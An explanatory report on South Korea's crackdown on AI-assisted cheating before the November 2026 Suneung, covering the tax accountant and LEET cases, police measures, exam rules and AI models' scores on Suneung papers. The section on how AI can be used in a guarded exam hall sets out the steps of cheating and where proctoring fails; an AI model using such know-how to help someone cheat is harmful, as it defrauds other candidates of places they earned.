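# South Korea's crackdown on AI-assisted cheating before the November 2026 Suneung

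## What is the Suneung, and how was it guarded before November 2026?

In November 2026, days before South Korea's national college entrance exam, the year's top scorer in the certified tax accountant exam admitted cheating with digital devices and AI. The government rushed out new controls for the entrance exam, including extra inspections, a planned ten-year exam ban and a reward of 100 million won (about $75,000) for reports of cheating. President Lee Jae Myung called cheating on the exam "a crime as serious as corruption by public officials" (*Lee reiterates $75,000 reward for reporting cheating on CSAT*, The Korea Times, 2026).

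The Suneung is South Korea's College Scholastic Ability Test (CSAT), and its name is a contraction of the full Korean title. The Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation (KICE), a public research institute, sets and marks it under the Ministry of Education. KICE bases the questions on the high-school curriculum and aims to measure whether a candidate can cope with university study. The exam is held once a year, normally on the third Thursday of November.

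Officials label each exam by the academic year in which test-takers would start university. The Korean academic year starts in March, so the exam of 19 November 2026 is officially the Suneung for the 2027 academic year. "The 2026 Suneung" in a Korean headline usually means the exam of 13 November 2025.

### The day and the candidates

Candidates must be in their rooms by 08:10. Those who take every section finish at 17:45.

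| Period | Section | Time | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean language | 08:40–10:00 | 45 |
| 2 | Mathematics | 10:30–12:10 | 30 |
| 3 | English | 13:10–14:20 | 45, of which 17 listening |
| 4 | Korean history | 14:50–15:20 | 20 |
| 4 | Inquiry (up to two subjects in social studies, science or vocational education) | 15:35–16:37 | 20 per subject |
| 5 | Second foreign language or Classical Chinese | 17:05–17:45 | 30 |

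Only Korean history is compulsory, and skipping it voids the whole result. Every question is multiple choice except for nine in mathematics, which ask for a whole number. The answers to a whole section therefore fit in a single line of digits, which makes them easy to mark by machine but also easy to pass along.

To accommodate the exam, the stock market opens late, police give lifts to candidates who are running behind, and planes stay on the ground during the English listening test. For security, the question setters live in closed premises before the exam with police and intelligence officers on site, and the papers reach the test districts only three days ahead.

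Teachers guard the exam halls. 문 (2026), in the iNews24 report *李, 필리핀 현지서 '수능 비상 점검' 화상 회의 주재*, gives 1,312 test centres and about 75,000 proctors for the 2026 exam, before the government added more. There is roughly one proctor for every seven candidates, though proctors take turns and are not all in the rooms at once. A room holds at most 28 candidates. Proctors work under strict warnings not to disturb anyone by talking, standing in front of a desk or sniffling, which makes it hard to inspect a nervous 18-year-old's glasses closely.

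The 2026 exam had 551,864 registered candidates. About 196,000 of them were repeat takers, the most in 23 years and more than a third of the total, according to *올해 수능에 N수생 20만명 몰렸다… 23년 만에 최대치* (고, 2026), a report in the daily Segye Ilbo. The number of current high-school students fell by about 16,000. *올 수능 N수생이 변수…“선택형 시험 마지막”에 졸업생 대거 가세* (이데일리, 2026), from the business daily Edaily, attributes the rise in repeat takers to this being the last Suneung in which candidates could choose elective subjects. From November 2027 everyone will take the same papers in mathematics and in social studies and science, so graduates who had prepared for the old format had one more chance to use it.

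### Scores, admissions and fairness

Universities admit students in two rounds. In the early round they look mostly at school records, essays and interviews, though many departments also require a minimum Suneung grade. In the regular round, which comes after the Suneung results, the Suneung score counts most.

What goes into that score is largely a comparison with other candidates. English, Korean history and the second language have fixed thresholds, and the candidate receives only a grade. For Korean, mathematics and the inquiry subjects KICE reports a percentile, a grade and a standardised score. In Korean and mathematics the scale has a target mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that, in outline,

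standardised score = 100 + 20 × (raw score − mean raw score) ÷ standard deviation of raw scores.

Suppose the mean is 65 and the standard deviation 20. A raw score of 85 becomes 120. If the others had done better and the mean were 75, the same 85 would be worth 110. (In practice KICE first adjusts the scores on elective questions, using how each group of candidates did on the common ones.)

One cheat among half a million candidates has a negligible effect on the mean score. But a university department has a fixed number of places, so a candidate who gets in by cheating takes the place of the one just below the cut-off. This is roughly what Lee meant in saying that cheating "steals the lifelong efforts of hundreds of thousands of test-takers", although the number of victims per cheat is closer to one.

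People feel this way partly because the stakes are high. The Korea Times notes that university admission can heavily affect a Korean's career prospects, and many families treat the exam as the end point of years of study. The exam is also standardized. Everyone who chooses a given subject takes the same paper at the same time, and a machine marks it without regard to the candidate's family. School records and interviews leave more room for a teacher's judgement or a parent's help, so many people see the Suneung as the part of admissions that money and connections can influence least.

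Critics have long pointed out that wealthier families buy more preparation for the exam. In 2023 more than three quarters of pupils had some private tuition, and average spending reached 434,000 won a month per pupil. The electives had also become a grievance. *졸업생 17만명·사탐런 역대 최대…입시업계 "수능 유불리 커졌다"* (송, 2026), a September 2026 report for the news agency Newspim, described record shifts of candidates into social studies and into probability and statistics, and said admissions analysts thought that luck in the choice of subject now counted for more. Since a standardised score depends on who else takes the paper, strong candidates moving into a subject can lower the scores of those already there. The exam's reputation for fairness was therefore under some strain before anyone raised the issue of cameras, but people still believed that candidates' answers were their own.

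### The phone ring of 2004

Cheating at the exam of 17 November 2004 had already broken that belief once. Groups of candidates in the south-western city of Gwangju smuggled in mobile phones. Strong students signalled their answers to helpers outside, who collected them and texted them to other candidates in the halls. Police searched messages stored by phone companies and found more groups elsewhere, and the ministry voided the scores of hundreds of candidates.

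The scheme needed many people, which greatly helped the police. Somebody had to know the answers, somebody had to relay them, and every recipient was a possible witness. An AI model that can read a photograph of a question removes the need for the strong student and most of the other participants.

For the next exam, in November 2005, the ministry banned phones and other electronic devices from the halls, cut the number of candidates per room from 32 to 28 and gave corridor proctors hand-held metal detectors. It also began issuing every candidate a mechanical pencil so that nobody needed to bring one. Over the following two decades, the list of banned items grew as new products went on sale, and came to include smartwatches, wireless earphones and electronic cigarettes. The system was designed for objects that a teacher could recognise on sight or that a candidate would hand over when asked.

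### The rules as they stood in October 2026

KICE published its instructions for the 2026 exam on 15 October, a month before the scandal broke. *'스마트 안경' 착용시 수능 무효...다음해 응시자격도 정지* (박, 2026), another iNews24 report, summarizes the main points. KICE named smart glasses, which can carry a camera and a display, on its list of banned items for the first time, after proctors had caught people wearing them at other exams that year. Anyone who had brought a phone, smartwatch, smart glasses or similar device had to hand it in before the first period.

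A candidate who kept a wireless device and wore it during the exam lost the whole result and could not sit the following year's exam. A candidate who had a device but did not wear or use it also lost the result, but was not banned. The authorities did not have to prove in either case that the device had supplied an answer. This was sensible, because a proctor who finds a pair of smart glasses cannot quickly tell how they have been used.

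Because the Suneung is held once a year, the two penalties differ by a full year. Someone who lost the November 2026 result for possession could try again in November 2027. Someone with the one-year ban would have to wait until November 2028, for university entry in March 2029, and would take the exam in its new format.

Proctors could ask to check a candidate's glasses before or during the exam, and could treat a refusal as serious cheating. This power did not extend to general searches of bodies or bags, and it was of little use against a device that looked ordinary. Candidates also did not pass through routine metal screening at the gate. 박 (2026), in *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어*, reports that the ministry put forward a plan for such screening after the exam.

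Small items were another gap. Until the day before the exam, candidates could bring their own correction tape, erasers and pencil leads, according to *아차 하는 순간 걸린다…최근 5년간 수능 부정행위 적발 1위는 ‘이 행동’*, a Wikitree news report (김, 2026).

On the day KICE published the instructions, a union of secondary-school teachers announced a nationwide petition against a system that, in its view, put too much of the burden and risk of running the exam on individual teachers. A teacher who wrongly accuses a candidate in the middle of the mathematics paper may ruin a year of that person's life and hear from the parents' lawyer, while one who misses a pair of smart glasses will probably face no consequences. The October rules gave proctors more to look for but did not reduce the risk of making an accusation.

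### Who was getting caught

Judging by figures from earlier years, the exam seems to have had very little high-tech cheating, or very little that anyone noticed. Proctors recorded 1,229 violations in the five exams from November 2021 to November 2025, or about 246 a year. 김 reports these figures from an analysis by Etoos, a private education company, of data the ministry sent to the National Assembly.

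| Type of violation | Cases over five exams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing after the final bell | 479 | 39.0% |
| Not handing in a banned item | 348 | 28.3% |
| Breaking the fourth-period rules | 286 | 23.3% |
| Keeping forbidden material, such as a textbook, during the exam | 92 | 7.5% |
| Other | 24 | 2.0% |

Much of this is not what most people would call cheating. Writing after the bell includes noting answers on the slip that candidates use to estimate their score at home. In the fourth period, a candidate with two inquiry subjects must work on them in the order of registration, and having the wrong paper out counts as a violation. A textbook forgotten in the desk drawer counts as a violation under the fourth row. Etoos concluded that carelessness was far more common than deliberate acts such as copying from a neighbour.

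The November 2025 exam had 279 cases, slightly more than the average. The year-on-year changes that 박 reports imply that 102 were for writing after the bell, 74 for fourth-period breaches, 53 for simple electronic devices, 31 for smart devices and 19 for other violations. Nearly 494,000 people sat the exam, so proctors caught about one candidate in 1,800 for any violation and about one in 16,000 with a smart device.

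The ministry's figures are reassuring only to the extent that proctors could detect violations. Proctors can see from across the room when a candidate keeps writing after the bell or has the wrong paper on the desk, and a phone left in a coat pocket tends to ring. But a camera small enough to escape notice would not appear in the statistics, however many candidates used one. The figures are therefore a decent count of careless candidates but only a minimum for hidden devices, and nobody knew how much higher the true number was.

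### The people in charge

Five politicians were repeatedly involved in what followed. Lee Jae Myung, the president, took personal charge of the response and promoted the reward on social media. Han Sung-sook, the prime minister, announced the main measures in a public statement on 17 November. Choi Kyo-jin was education minister until 22 November, when he resigned over the confusion that the late rule changes had caused (Jung, 2026, *Education minister resigns amid backlash over CSAT anti-cheating measures*). Kim Min-seok leads the ruling Democratic Party, which had to get any change in the law through the National Assembly. Jang Dong-hyuk leads the conservative People Power Party, the main opposition.

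## Which cheating cases set off the alarm?

The tax accountant exam's top scorer confessed to cheating on 15 November 2026, four days before the Suneung. Allegations against the person who got a perfect score on the law school entrance test then heightened concern, according to The Korea Times. Like the Suneung, both exams relied mainly on proctors watching a room, so a trick that worked in one would probably work in the others.

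### Smart glasses in the licensing exams

The Human Resources Development Service of Korea (HRDK), an agency under the labour ministry, runs the tax accountant exam and hundreds of other licensing exams, including those for gas engineers and estate agents. On 17 April, eight days before the first stage of the tax accountant exam, HRDK warned staff in a group chat about cheating with smart glasses and miniature cameras. It also told every test site to have at least one metal detector ready.

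Little of this reached the exam rooms, according to documents that HRDK later gave an opposition lawmaker, described in *세무사 1차 감독 매뉴얼엔 AI 기기 안내 없었다* (이, 2026). The guide for proctors had no advice on recognising smart glasses and no procedure for using the detector, and HRDK did not check whether proctors had used one.

TOEIC is a private English test that many Korean employers ask for. Its organiser announced in June that proctors had caught one candidate with smart glasses on 10 May and another on 31 May. The Korea Times' *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea* (2026) calls these the first such cases detected in the country. 이 (2026), in *어떤 게 AI 안경?*, reports that proctors also caught five people with smart glasses in HRDK's own licensing exams in May and June.

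HRDK's main response to the five cases came only in late October, during a parliamentary committee's audit of the agency. Kim Tae-seon, a ruling-party lawmaker, held up a pair of AI glasses and an ordinary horn-rimmed pair and asked whether anyone could tell them apart. The head of HRDK promised a new kind of supervisor, the "AI inspector". The agency was also talking with the public body that handles radio spectrum about technical ways to block the devices, according to 서울신문's *국가자격시험서도 ‘AI 안경’ 부정행위…“별도 감독직 개설”* (2026).

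The inspectors started within days. HRDK sent 221 of them to an engineering exam on 25 October and 106 to the estate agent exam on 31 October. They walk around the site and check for small lights or sounds from devices. They can also use a metal detector or an app that picks up Bluetooth signals, though a signal in a full room does not show whose device it comes from. *AI 안경 쓰고 있었다...또 다른 국가 자격증 시험에서 '부정행위'* (김, 2026) reports that on the first day an inspector caught a candidate writing answers while wearing smart glasses. This may have been luck, but it suggests that ordinary proctors had been missing some cheating.

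By 16 November HRDK had confirmed twelve smart-glasses cases for the year, twice the number known until then. It had referred nine to the police or was about to. The details in 이 (2026), in *“AI 안경이죠?” 감독관이 묻자, 도망친 수험생…경찰 수사 의뢰*, show how much depended on what a proctor happened to see:

- In Ulsan, a candidate was writing answers with smart glasses on. HRDK went to the police.
- In Incheon, a candidate at the estate agent exam kept touching the glasses. Proctors treated it as cheating, but HRDK could not confirm that the candidate had written answers while wearing them, so it did not ask for an investigation.
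- In Busan, a candidate refused to let a proctor check the glasses and walked out. HRDK voided the result and planned to ask the police to investigate.

These confirmed violations show that people were taking AI devices into national exams. They are weaker evidence of how well the devices worked, since a candidate can wear smart glasses and still get no useful answer.

Most of the preparation for the Suneung also concerned AI glasses. At the end of October, the authorities were seeking criminal charges and a three-year exam ban for cheating with them, according to CNA's *South Korea seeks criminal charges, 3-year exam ban for cheating* (2026). On 11 November, the Seoul education office trained staff to recognise the glasses. The tax accountant case later turned out not to involve glasses.

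### A score that looked too good

The tax accountant exam has a multiple-choice stage in April and a written stage in July. In the first stage of the 63rd exam, the top scorer got 159 of 160 questions right.

| Stage | Subject | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Public finance | 97.5 |
| First | Introduction to tax law | 100 |
| First | Introduction to accounting | 100 |
| First | Commercial law | 100 |
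| Second | Accounting, part 1 | 96 |
| Second | Accounting, part 2 | 95 |
| Second | Tax law, part 1 | 57 |
| Second | Tax law, part 2 | 83.5 |

The first-stage average is 99.375. The papers count double in the second stage, which gives 663 out of 800, an average of 82.875. The pass mark was 49.75.

The perfect mark in introductory tax law attracted the most attention. The 16,856 people who took that paper averaged 30.18 points, or about 12 questions right out of 40, and 74.21% scored below 40 points, which was enough on its own to fail them. *세무사 수석합격자 … 부정행위 인정* (김, 2026) gives these figures and describes another oddity, that the person with the perfect mark went on to score only 57 in the first written tax law paper.

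The full marks in three subjects are stronger evidence of cheating than the 57, because the tax law and accounting papers contain calculations that most candidates struggle to finish in time. Tax accountants and tax lawyers called the first-stage result "close to impossible". The 57 was still above the average needed to pass, and writing an essay on tax law is a different skill from answering multiple-choice questions. Also, the top scorer among nearly 17,000 candidates will usually have unusual marks.

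The top scorer had published the marks himself. In an account published on 11 November, he said he had studied for about two years and passed both stages at the first attempt. When readers began to suspect he had used smart glasses, he denied it. He asked in an interview why anyone would study if AI glasses could get full marks, and said he had answered the questions he did not know by ruling out wrong options. On 13 November, HRDK said it had found nothing unusual in the running or marking of the exam.

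Suspicion also fell on the runner-up, who posted a video on 12 November to answer the rumours. He showed his scores and worn textbooks, and said that he had hardly ever worn glasses and wore none in the exam (서, 2026, *'AI 안경' 논란에 카메라 켠 세무사 차석 합격자*). The only reported reason to suspect him was his high mark in a year when cheating was suspected.

### The confession of 15 November

Two days after HRDK's all-clear, the top scorer appeared on his lawyer's YouTube channel and said that coming first was "not the result of fair effort" (translated in The Straits Times, *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI*, 2026). He said he had used a miniature camera, a generative AI model and a smartphone to cheat in both stages of the exam, and had used the same method in the first stage of the certified public accountant (CPA) exam. He withheld the details from the public to avoid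 helping imitators, but promised to tell investigators everything.

His reasons were ordinary. He had left a good job to start a business, which did badly, and he wanted to make his parents proud again. He was in his thirties and afraid that a professional exam might take many years.

He had cheated, as people suspected, but with a different device. This mattered for the Suneung because the October rules let proctors check glasses but did little to stop anyone using a hidden camera.

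The top scorer's seats near the front made the case worse for HRDK. *세무사 수석, AI 이용 부정행위 자수⋯감독관 앞에서도 사용했다* (이, 2026) reports that he sat in the middle of the second row in April and in the middle of the front row in July, with two proctors in the room each time. All four proctors later told HRDK that they had noticed nothing suspicious. If the confession is accurate, he photographed the papers and read the answers within a few metres of the proctor's desk both times. HRDK had given the proctors no instructions for finding such a device, so it would be unfair to blame their laziness.

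Jung (2026), in *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI*, asks whether the test-taker would have been caught if he had scored lower or kept quieter. He probably would not have been. The second-stage pass mark was below 50, so he could have scored over 30 points lower on average and still got the licence. No proctor, detector or marking check raised the alarm. His high score and his decision to publish it exposed him, and a more careful cheat would avoid both. This doesn't show that many others cheated undetected, but the lack of earlier cases is weak evidence that they didn't.

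The main part of the confession has held up. On 8 December the National Tax Service voided his result and barred him from the exam for five years, after a committee reviewed documents on the case. In the video he said he had read the answers on a smartphone, but The Korea Times' *NTS invalidates top scorer's tax accountant exam result for cheating* (2026) says he told police he used a separate small screen, with the AI running on a laptop at his home. The only evidence so far that he cheated on the CPA exam is his own admission.

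### The investigation

Seoul police opened a formal investigation on the day of the confession and assigned it to the unit for public-sector crime. At about ten that evening, the top scorer's lawyer brought in a miniature camera, a laptop and a phone (김, 2026, *“AI 글라스·이어폰 없어”…세무사 시험 수석, 초소형 카메라·노트북·휴대폰 등 제출*). He had said that some of his equipment was damaged. Police set out to learn from the devices how he had cheated and whether he had help (강, 2026, *경찰, 'AI 부정행위' 세무사 수석 합격자 수사…전자기기 분석*).

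Under the Tax Accountant Act, cheating leads to a voided result and a five-year ban. For a criminal case, the police considered the more general offences of fraud, obstruction of business, and obstruction of official duties by deception. The last roughly means tricking a public body into a decision it would not otherwise have made.

The labour ministry said on 15 November that it would cancel his pass and draw up a plan for the whole licensing system by the end of the year, according to 이 (2026), in *“초소형 카메라 찍고 답 전송받아”… ‘AI 커닝’ 쇼크, 수능도 초비상*. A day later it was considering an inquiry into HRDK. The agency had previously shredded answer sheets and let exam materials leak, according to 서울신문's *연 74만명 자격증 관장하는데… 못 미더운 ‘사고 백화점’ 산인공* (2026). The government also said it would check all 528 types of licensing exam that HRDK had held in 2026 for AI-assisted cheating.

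### The perfect score in the law school test

In July 2026 a 32-year-old student answered all 70 questions correctly on the Legal Education Eligibility Test (LEET), the aptitude test for Korean law schools. He was reportedly the first person to do so since the test began in 2008. He later published a best-selling book on how he improved his exam results.

On 6 October he showed his test booklet on a popular YouTube channel. Viewers noticed that it had very few markings for a test with long reading passages. They also noticed that he had changed his answers to questions 25 to 29, and that his original answers were the correct ones for questions 24 to 28. Some concluded that he had copied a list of answers from outside and slipped by one line. This theory spread widely after the tax accountant's confession.

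He denied cheating and blamed the slip on a lapse of concentration, though he accepted that such a pattern was unlikely to arise by chance. The pattern suggests that he copied a list of answers one line out of place, but a candidate who works out the answers himself and enters them in the wrong row would produce the same pattern. The Straits Times' *Man in South Korea dies of apparent suicide* (2026) rightly notes that the markings alone do not establish cheating. A clean booklet is even weaker evidence, since some people don't underline.

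The allegations soon extended to the November 2025 Suneung because he had missed only one question. A student who claimed to have tutored him days before that exam said he had lacked basic knowledge of biology, one of his subjects. He first denied having had lessons, then said he had taken some. 채 (2026) reported in *수능, AI에 진작 뚫렸나... 시험 이틀 앞두고 충격받은 수험생·학부모* on 17 November that no objective evidence of cheating had emerged. The tutor's story is a reason to investigate, but it is one person's account of what someone else knew a year earlier.

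On 18 November a lawyer filed a criminal complaint alleging that the man had used AI in both exams. A second lawyer filed a complaint about possible fraud against buyers of the man's book. The accused man offered to settle the matter publicly by livestreaming himself taking the Korean section of the new Suneung on exam day. This could have shown his ability in November 2026, but not how he had got his earlier results.

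He did not appear at the studio on 19 November, and news of his death came that afternoon. Police called it an apparent suicide. The National Forensic Service found no signs of foul play, according to The Korea Times' *No signs of foul play found in autopsy of LEET top scorer* (2026). A note believed to be his reportedly mentioned exhaustion but not the allegations.

Police said they would keep investigating the allegations, which remain unproved. A court will probably never rule on them, because Korean law does not allow the prosecution of someone who has died. Jung (2026) reports in *Man with perfect LEET score found dead amid AI cheating allegations* that the case led Prime Minister Han Sung-sook to order the education ministry to keep all papers from the November 2025 Suneung until further notice. Investigators can therefore still examine the man's answer sheet and those of other candidates.

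### Boasts, rumours and the police task force

In the days after 15 November, people began claiming online that they had done the same. One wrote that they had used AI in "the 24 Suneung" and gotten into a medical school in the Seoul area. Another claimed to have been less greedy and settled for a junior civil service post. *경찰 "AI 부정행위 자백·의심글도 추적⋯중대한 범죄행위"* (김, 2026) quotes both posts.

Posts like these are very weak evidence. They are anonymous and quick to write, and that week they were sure to get attention. The first could refer to the Suneung of November 2023, going by the official label, or that of November 2024, going by the calendar year. A candidate in the 2023 exam would have had weaker AI models to use. Still, the police could hardly ignore the posts, since days earlier most people would have found the tax accountant's story hard to believe too.

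Other people posted accusations of cheating, and rumours spread about the exams for customs brokers and property appraisers, a civil service exam, recruitment at the state power company and transfer exams at several universities. The usual argument was that some scores were too high or that top scorers remembered the questions too exactly, but good candidates also score high and remember questions exactly.

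Some suspicions rested on little evidence. At the Korean National Police University, a 10.75-point rise in the transfer exam's average cut-off in one year was enough to make people suspect AI. The police answered that the exam had been easier than the year before and that they had no tip-offs or signs of AI-assisted cheating. Their account may need independent confirmation because they were speaking about their own university, but an easier exam is a good explanation for a higher cut-off.

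On 16 November the National Police Agency set up a task force on exam cheating and began a crackdown. It opened a hotline with the education ministry and other bodies. Besides candidates, police would pursue anyone who made or sold cheating equipment, or who shared or advertised methods. They would also trace people who confessed online and check whether they had cheated. A dedicated team would handle any case that looked organised.

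The task force's first figures came a day later. On 17 November, regional cyber units were looking into nine posts: seven confessions, one announcing a plan to cheat and one that fit neither group. 안 (2026) reports that these were preliminary inquiries, the step before police formally open a case, in *“나도 AI로 커닝했다” 자백글...경찰, 작성자 전격 내사 착수*.

Kim Jong-cheol, the nominee for national police chief, had his confirmation hearing on 18 November, the eve of the Suneung. He told lawmakers that police had received 14 cases of suspected AI-assisted exam cheating and were investigating eight of them. These cases may overlap with the nine posts, so adding the two figures could count some cases twice, and neither figure is a count of proven cheats.

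Kim was also asked about trade in cheating equipment, and said that, as far as he knew, the police were not investigating any specific cheating at the Suneung or the use of devices for it (라, 2026, *수능 AI 부정행위 '우려'…경찰청장 후보 "공모자까지 엄정 대응"*). The police had received the complaint against the LEET scorer, which did mention the Suneung, that same day.

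## How can AI be used in a guarded exam hall, and how well does it answer Suneung questions?

To get help from an AI model during an exam, a candidate has to capture the question, send it out of the hall, have the model answer it, and get the answer back to the desk before the bell rings. The exam authority only has to block one of these steps, but it has to do so without disturbing the other candidates.

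### The four steps

Candidates normally capture a question by photographing it. The camera needs a clear view of the page, so a candidate may hold the paper or their head oddly, or turn pages faster than anyone could read them. Inspectors can find a camera at the door, but during the exam proctors have to notice behaviour, which is much harder. None of the four proctors in the tax accountant case saw anything suspicious.

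The picture then has to leave the hall during the exam, which requires a radio signal. A scanner can detect the signal but can't easily trace it to one desk. The authorities can block the signal instead. 안 (2026), in *안경 벗기고 인터넷 끊고…AI 커닝에 달라진 세계 시험장*, reports that some countries cut internet access altogether during exam hours. This also cuts off people who have nothing to do with the exam.

The model usually runs on a computer far from the exam hall. Nobody in the hall can observe it working, and the main trace is whatever records its operator keeps. AI companies can restrict some functions on exam day, but this only works if every capable service takes part. Exam questions also look much like homework, so a service that refused all such questions would turn away many honest users.

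Finally, the answer has to reach the candidate. It may be only a single digit, but sending it takes a second signal and a screen, speaker or other output that the candidate can see, hear or feel. Proctors can watch for odd glances, and inspectors can look for the device. At the November 2026 exam, only five of the 111 cases involving electronic devices were discovered through use of a device, according to 박. The other 106 were discovered through emergency phone alerts, Wi-Fi detection and other means. Many of those devices may never have been in use, so the figures don't prove that proctors are poor observers.

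Imperfect measures at several steps can add up. If each of four steps works for nine questions in ten, independently of the others, only about two answers in three get through (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### What changed since the phone rings

In the 2004 phone ring, strong students read the questions themselves and sent only their answers out of the hall, so nobody needed a camera. AI-assisted cheating adds a camera and an outgoing picture of the questions, which gives inspectors more to look for.

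Cheating with AI is easier in most other ways, because a model replaces both the strong students and the helpers who passed on their answers. Nobody who knows the subject has to risk their own result or finish early enough for others to copy.

Police can also use one arrest in a cheating ring to find the other members, which they can't do when someone cheats alone. But a lone cheat may still need a seller or someone to set up the equipment.

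AI-assisted cheating may also be harder to detect from answer sheets. When several candidates copy from one person, they copy the same mistakes, so investigators can look for sheets that share unusual wrong answers. Answers copied from a model that gets everything right would not show this pattern.

### Scores on the November 2026 papers

The best models now get full marks. The broadest test comes from a developer at Soonchunhyang University, who ran it right after KICE released the questions and answers. 이 (2026), in *AI로 수능 풀었더니…GPT·제미나이 '만점', 한국 모델은*, gives these totals:

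| Model | Score out of 450 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 450 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 449.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 449.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 438 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 434.5 |
| V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 432.7 |
| K-Exaone 2.5 (LG AI Research) | 414.7 |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | 392.8 |
| Raon-1 Mini Preview (Krafton) | 357.2 |
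| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro (KT) | 352.8 |

The models answered every elective in Korean and mathematics, plus English, Korean history and 17 inquiry subjects. The developer averaged the electives and counted the inquiry average twice, as if each model had taken two subjects. A score of 450 therefore means no mistakes in any subject or elective. The 0.4 points that two models lost are about what one wrong three-point answer in a single inquiry subject would take off the score.

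The models received the questions as text, with figures and graphs attached as images. They had no search engine or calculator, and the source mentions no time limit. The questions were too new to be in the training data. The comparison between models is less reliable, because some models could not take images and reasoning settings differed between models. These differences may partly explain why K-Exaone 2.5 scored only 70.7 out of 100 in the inquiry subjects, despite scoring 98 in Korean, 100 in mathematics, 96 in English and 50 out of 50 in Korean history.

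Cheaper models do worse, even among those from the same company. 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "아스트라 100점 vs 루나 83점"…수능 국어 푼 챗GPT, 오답 들여다보니*, tested two OpenAI models on the Korean paper on exam day. Astra scored 100 with either elective. Luna, which OpenAI designed for speed and low cost, scored 88 with speech and writing and 83 with language and media. Both answered all 17 reading questions correctly, including those on computer memory and defamation law. Luna lost marks on a classical novel and on grammar. In one question, it correctly noted that a presentation slide showed no tourist route but chose the option that assumed the slide did.

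Those marks would not have earned the top grade, which goes to roughly the best 4% of candidates. On the evening of the exam, 장 (2026), in *[2027 수능] 국어 95점·수학 확통 89점…1등급 커트라인 윤곽, 국어만 ‘껑충’*, reported estimated cut-offs of about 95 and 91 for the same two electives.

Mathematics separated the paid and free tools more clearly than English did. A Korea Times reporter uploaded the papers to three services, as Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, describes:

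| Service | English reading (28 questions) | Mathematics (46 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid | 28 | 46 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 |

The 46 mathematics questions include all three electives, while a real candidate answers 30. Of the 14 questions that the free version of ChatGPT missed, it answered only two incorrectly and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity skipped an English question with a chart and a mathematics question with a function graph because it could not read either figure reliably from the file.

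This test was not controlled. The reporter did not standardise the tools, and the official answers were already online, so a model with web access could have looked them up. The 12 unconfirmed answers suggest that free ChatGPT did not do so. The Soonchunhyang test is better evidence because it ruled out searching, and its top scores were just as high. In another trial, ChatGPT and Gemini got full marks in Korean, mathematics and English in about three minutes (김, 2026, *수능 풀어서 정답 알려줘" 챗GPT 시키자…3분 만에 국·영·수 풀어 '만점'*).

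### How recent this is

Scores from 2025 are out of date, but they show how quickly the third step stopped being an obstacle. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (Ga and Chang, 2025) tested three models available in May 2025 on the Earth Science I paper from November 2024. Given images of whole pages, they scored 4, 7 and 14 points out of 50, while random guessing would average 10. One model mistook a question about a galaxy's spectrum for one about a meteorite.

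The low scores are more striking because the exam had been public for half a year and could have been in the newer models' training data. Misread pages explained only some of the errors. When the researchers typed out the text and supplied the figures separately, the three models still gave a total of 36 wrong answers on the 20-question exam.

By the end of that year, AI models could also do well in mathematics. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on the exam held on 13 November 2025. They only used models released before the exam and digitised the questions within two hours of publication, so the models could not have memorised them. They set no time limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored 100 points under some conditions, and three models from other companies scored above 97. Calculus was the weakest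 area.

In the paper's tests, models did better with typed text than with images, but a cheat in the exam hall has only images. More reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 82.6 to 100 but took more computation, using about four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

The anonymous poster who claimed to have used AI in "the 24 Suneung" would have had even older models than the ones that failed in Earth Science. This makes the claim less believable but still possible, because the Korean and English sections have fewer diagrams.

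Trials on old papers are weaker evidence of how well a model can answer new questions. On 17 November 2026, a newspaper gave an AI model four literature questions from the previous year's Korean paper without the literary texts. The model got all four right, according to *지문없이 문제만 보여줬는데도…AI, 수능 문제 다 맞혀냈다* (장, 2026). Random guessing among five options would get all four right once in 625 attempts. The paper or the works may have been in the model's training data, or the wording of the options may have revealed the answers.

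### Is there enough time?

Mathematics has 30 questions in 100 minutes, which leaves 200 seconds per question. On exam day, a Segye Ilbo reporter tried a Suneung mathematics paper with AI glasses, and an answer appeared about ten seconds after the photograph (채 (2026), in *AI안경 쓰고 수능 풀어보니… 수학 15분 만에 풀고 90점 획득 [2027 수능]*). The model and the connection thus used about 5% of the time available:

10 seconds ÷ 200 seconds = 0.05.

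Thirty questions at ten seconds each would take five minutes. The whole trial took 15 minutes, leaving 85 to spare, so handling the device and the paper probably took longer than waiting for answers.

Other trials were slower. A YouTuber who had been weak at mathematics at school took about 51 minutes to answer 30 past Suneung questions and got five wrong, according to 김 (2026), in *'수학 6~7등급' 유명 유튜버, AI 안경 쓰고 수능 풀었더니⋯충격적 결과*. In 박 (2026), *AI 글래스 쓰고 국어영역 모의 수능 만점 기대한 결과*, the reporter tried the new Korean paper with glasses that had no display and gave up after 50 minutes, having answered six questions, all incorrectly.

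| Trial | Time allowed per question | Time used per question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answers on a display | 200 seconds | 30 seconds | 90 points | 채 |
| Mathematics, past questions | 200 seconds | 102 seconds | 25 of 30 right | 김 |
| Korean, voice only | 107 seconds | 500 seconds | 0 of 6 right | 박 |

None of these people had to hide what they were doing from a real proctor, so a cheat in the exam hall would take longer. But in mathematics, a cheat could be several times slower than the Segye reporter and still finish in time.

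### Where a cheat would still lose marks

In the Korean trial, the device failed mainly at reading the exam paper. The reporter needed about ten minutes to get it to recognise the first page. It lost track when a passage and its questions were on different pages, and slowed down when English technical terms appeared in Korean text. A colleague who played the proctor thought a neighbour would hear the device and a real proctor would easily catch the user. The trial involved one person with one unsuitable device, so its result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

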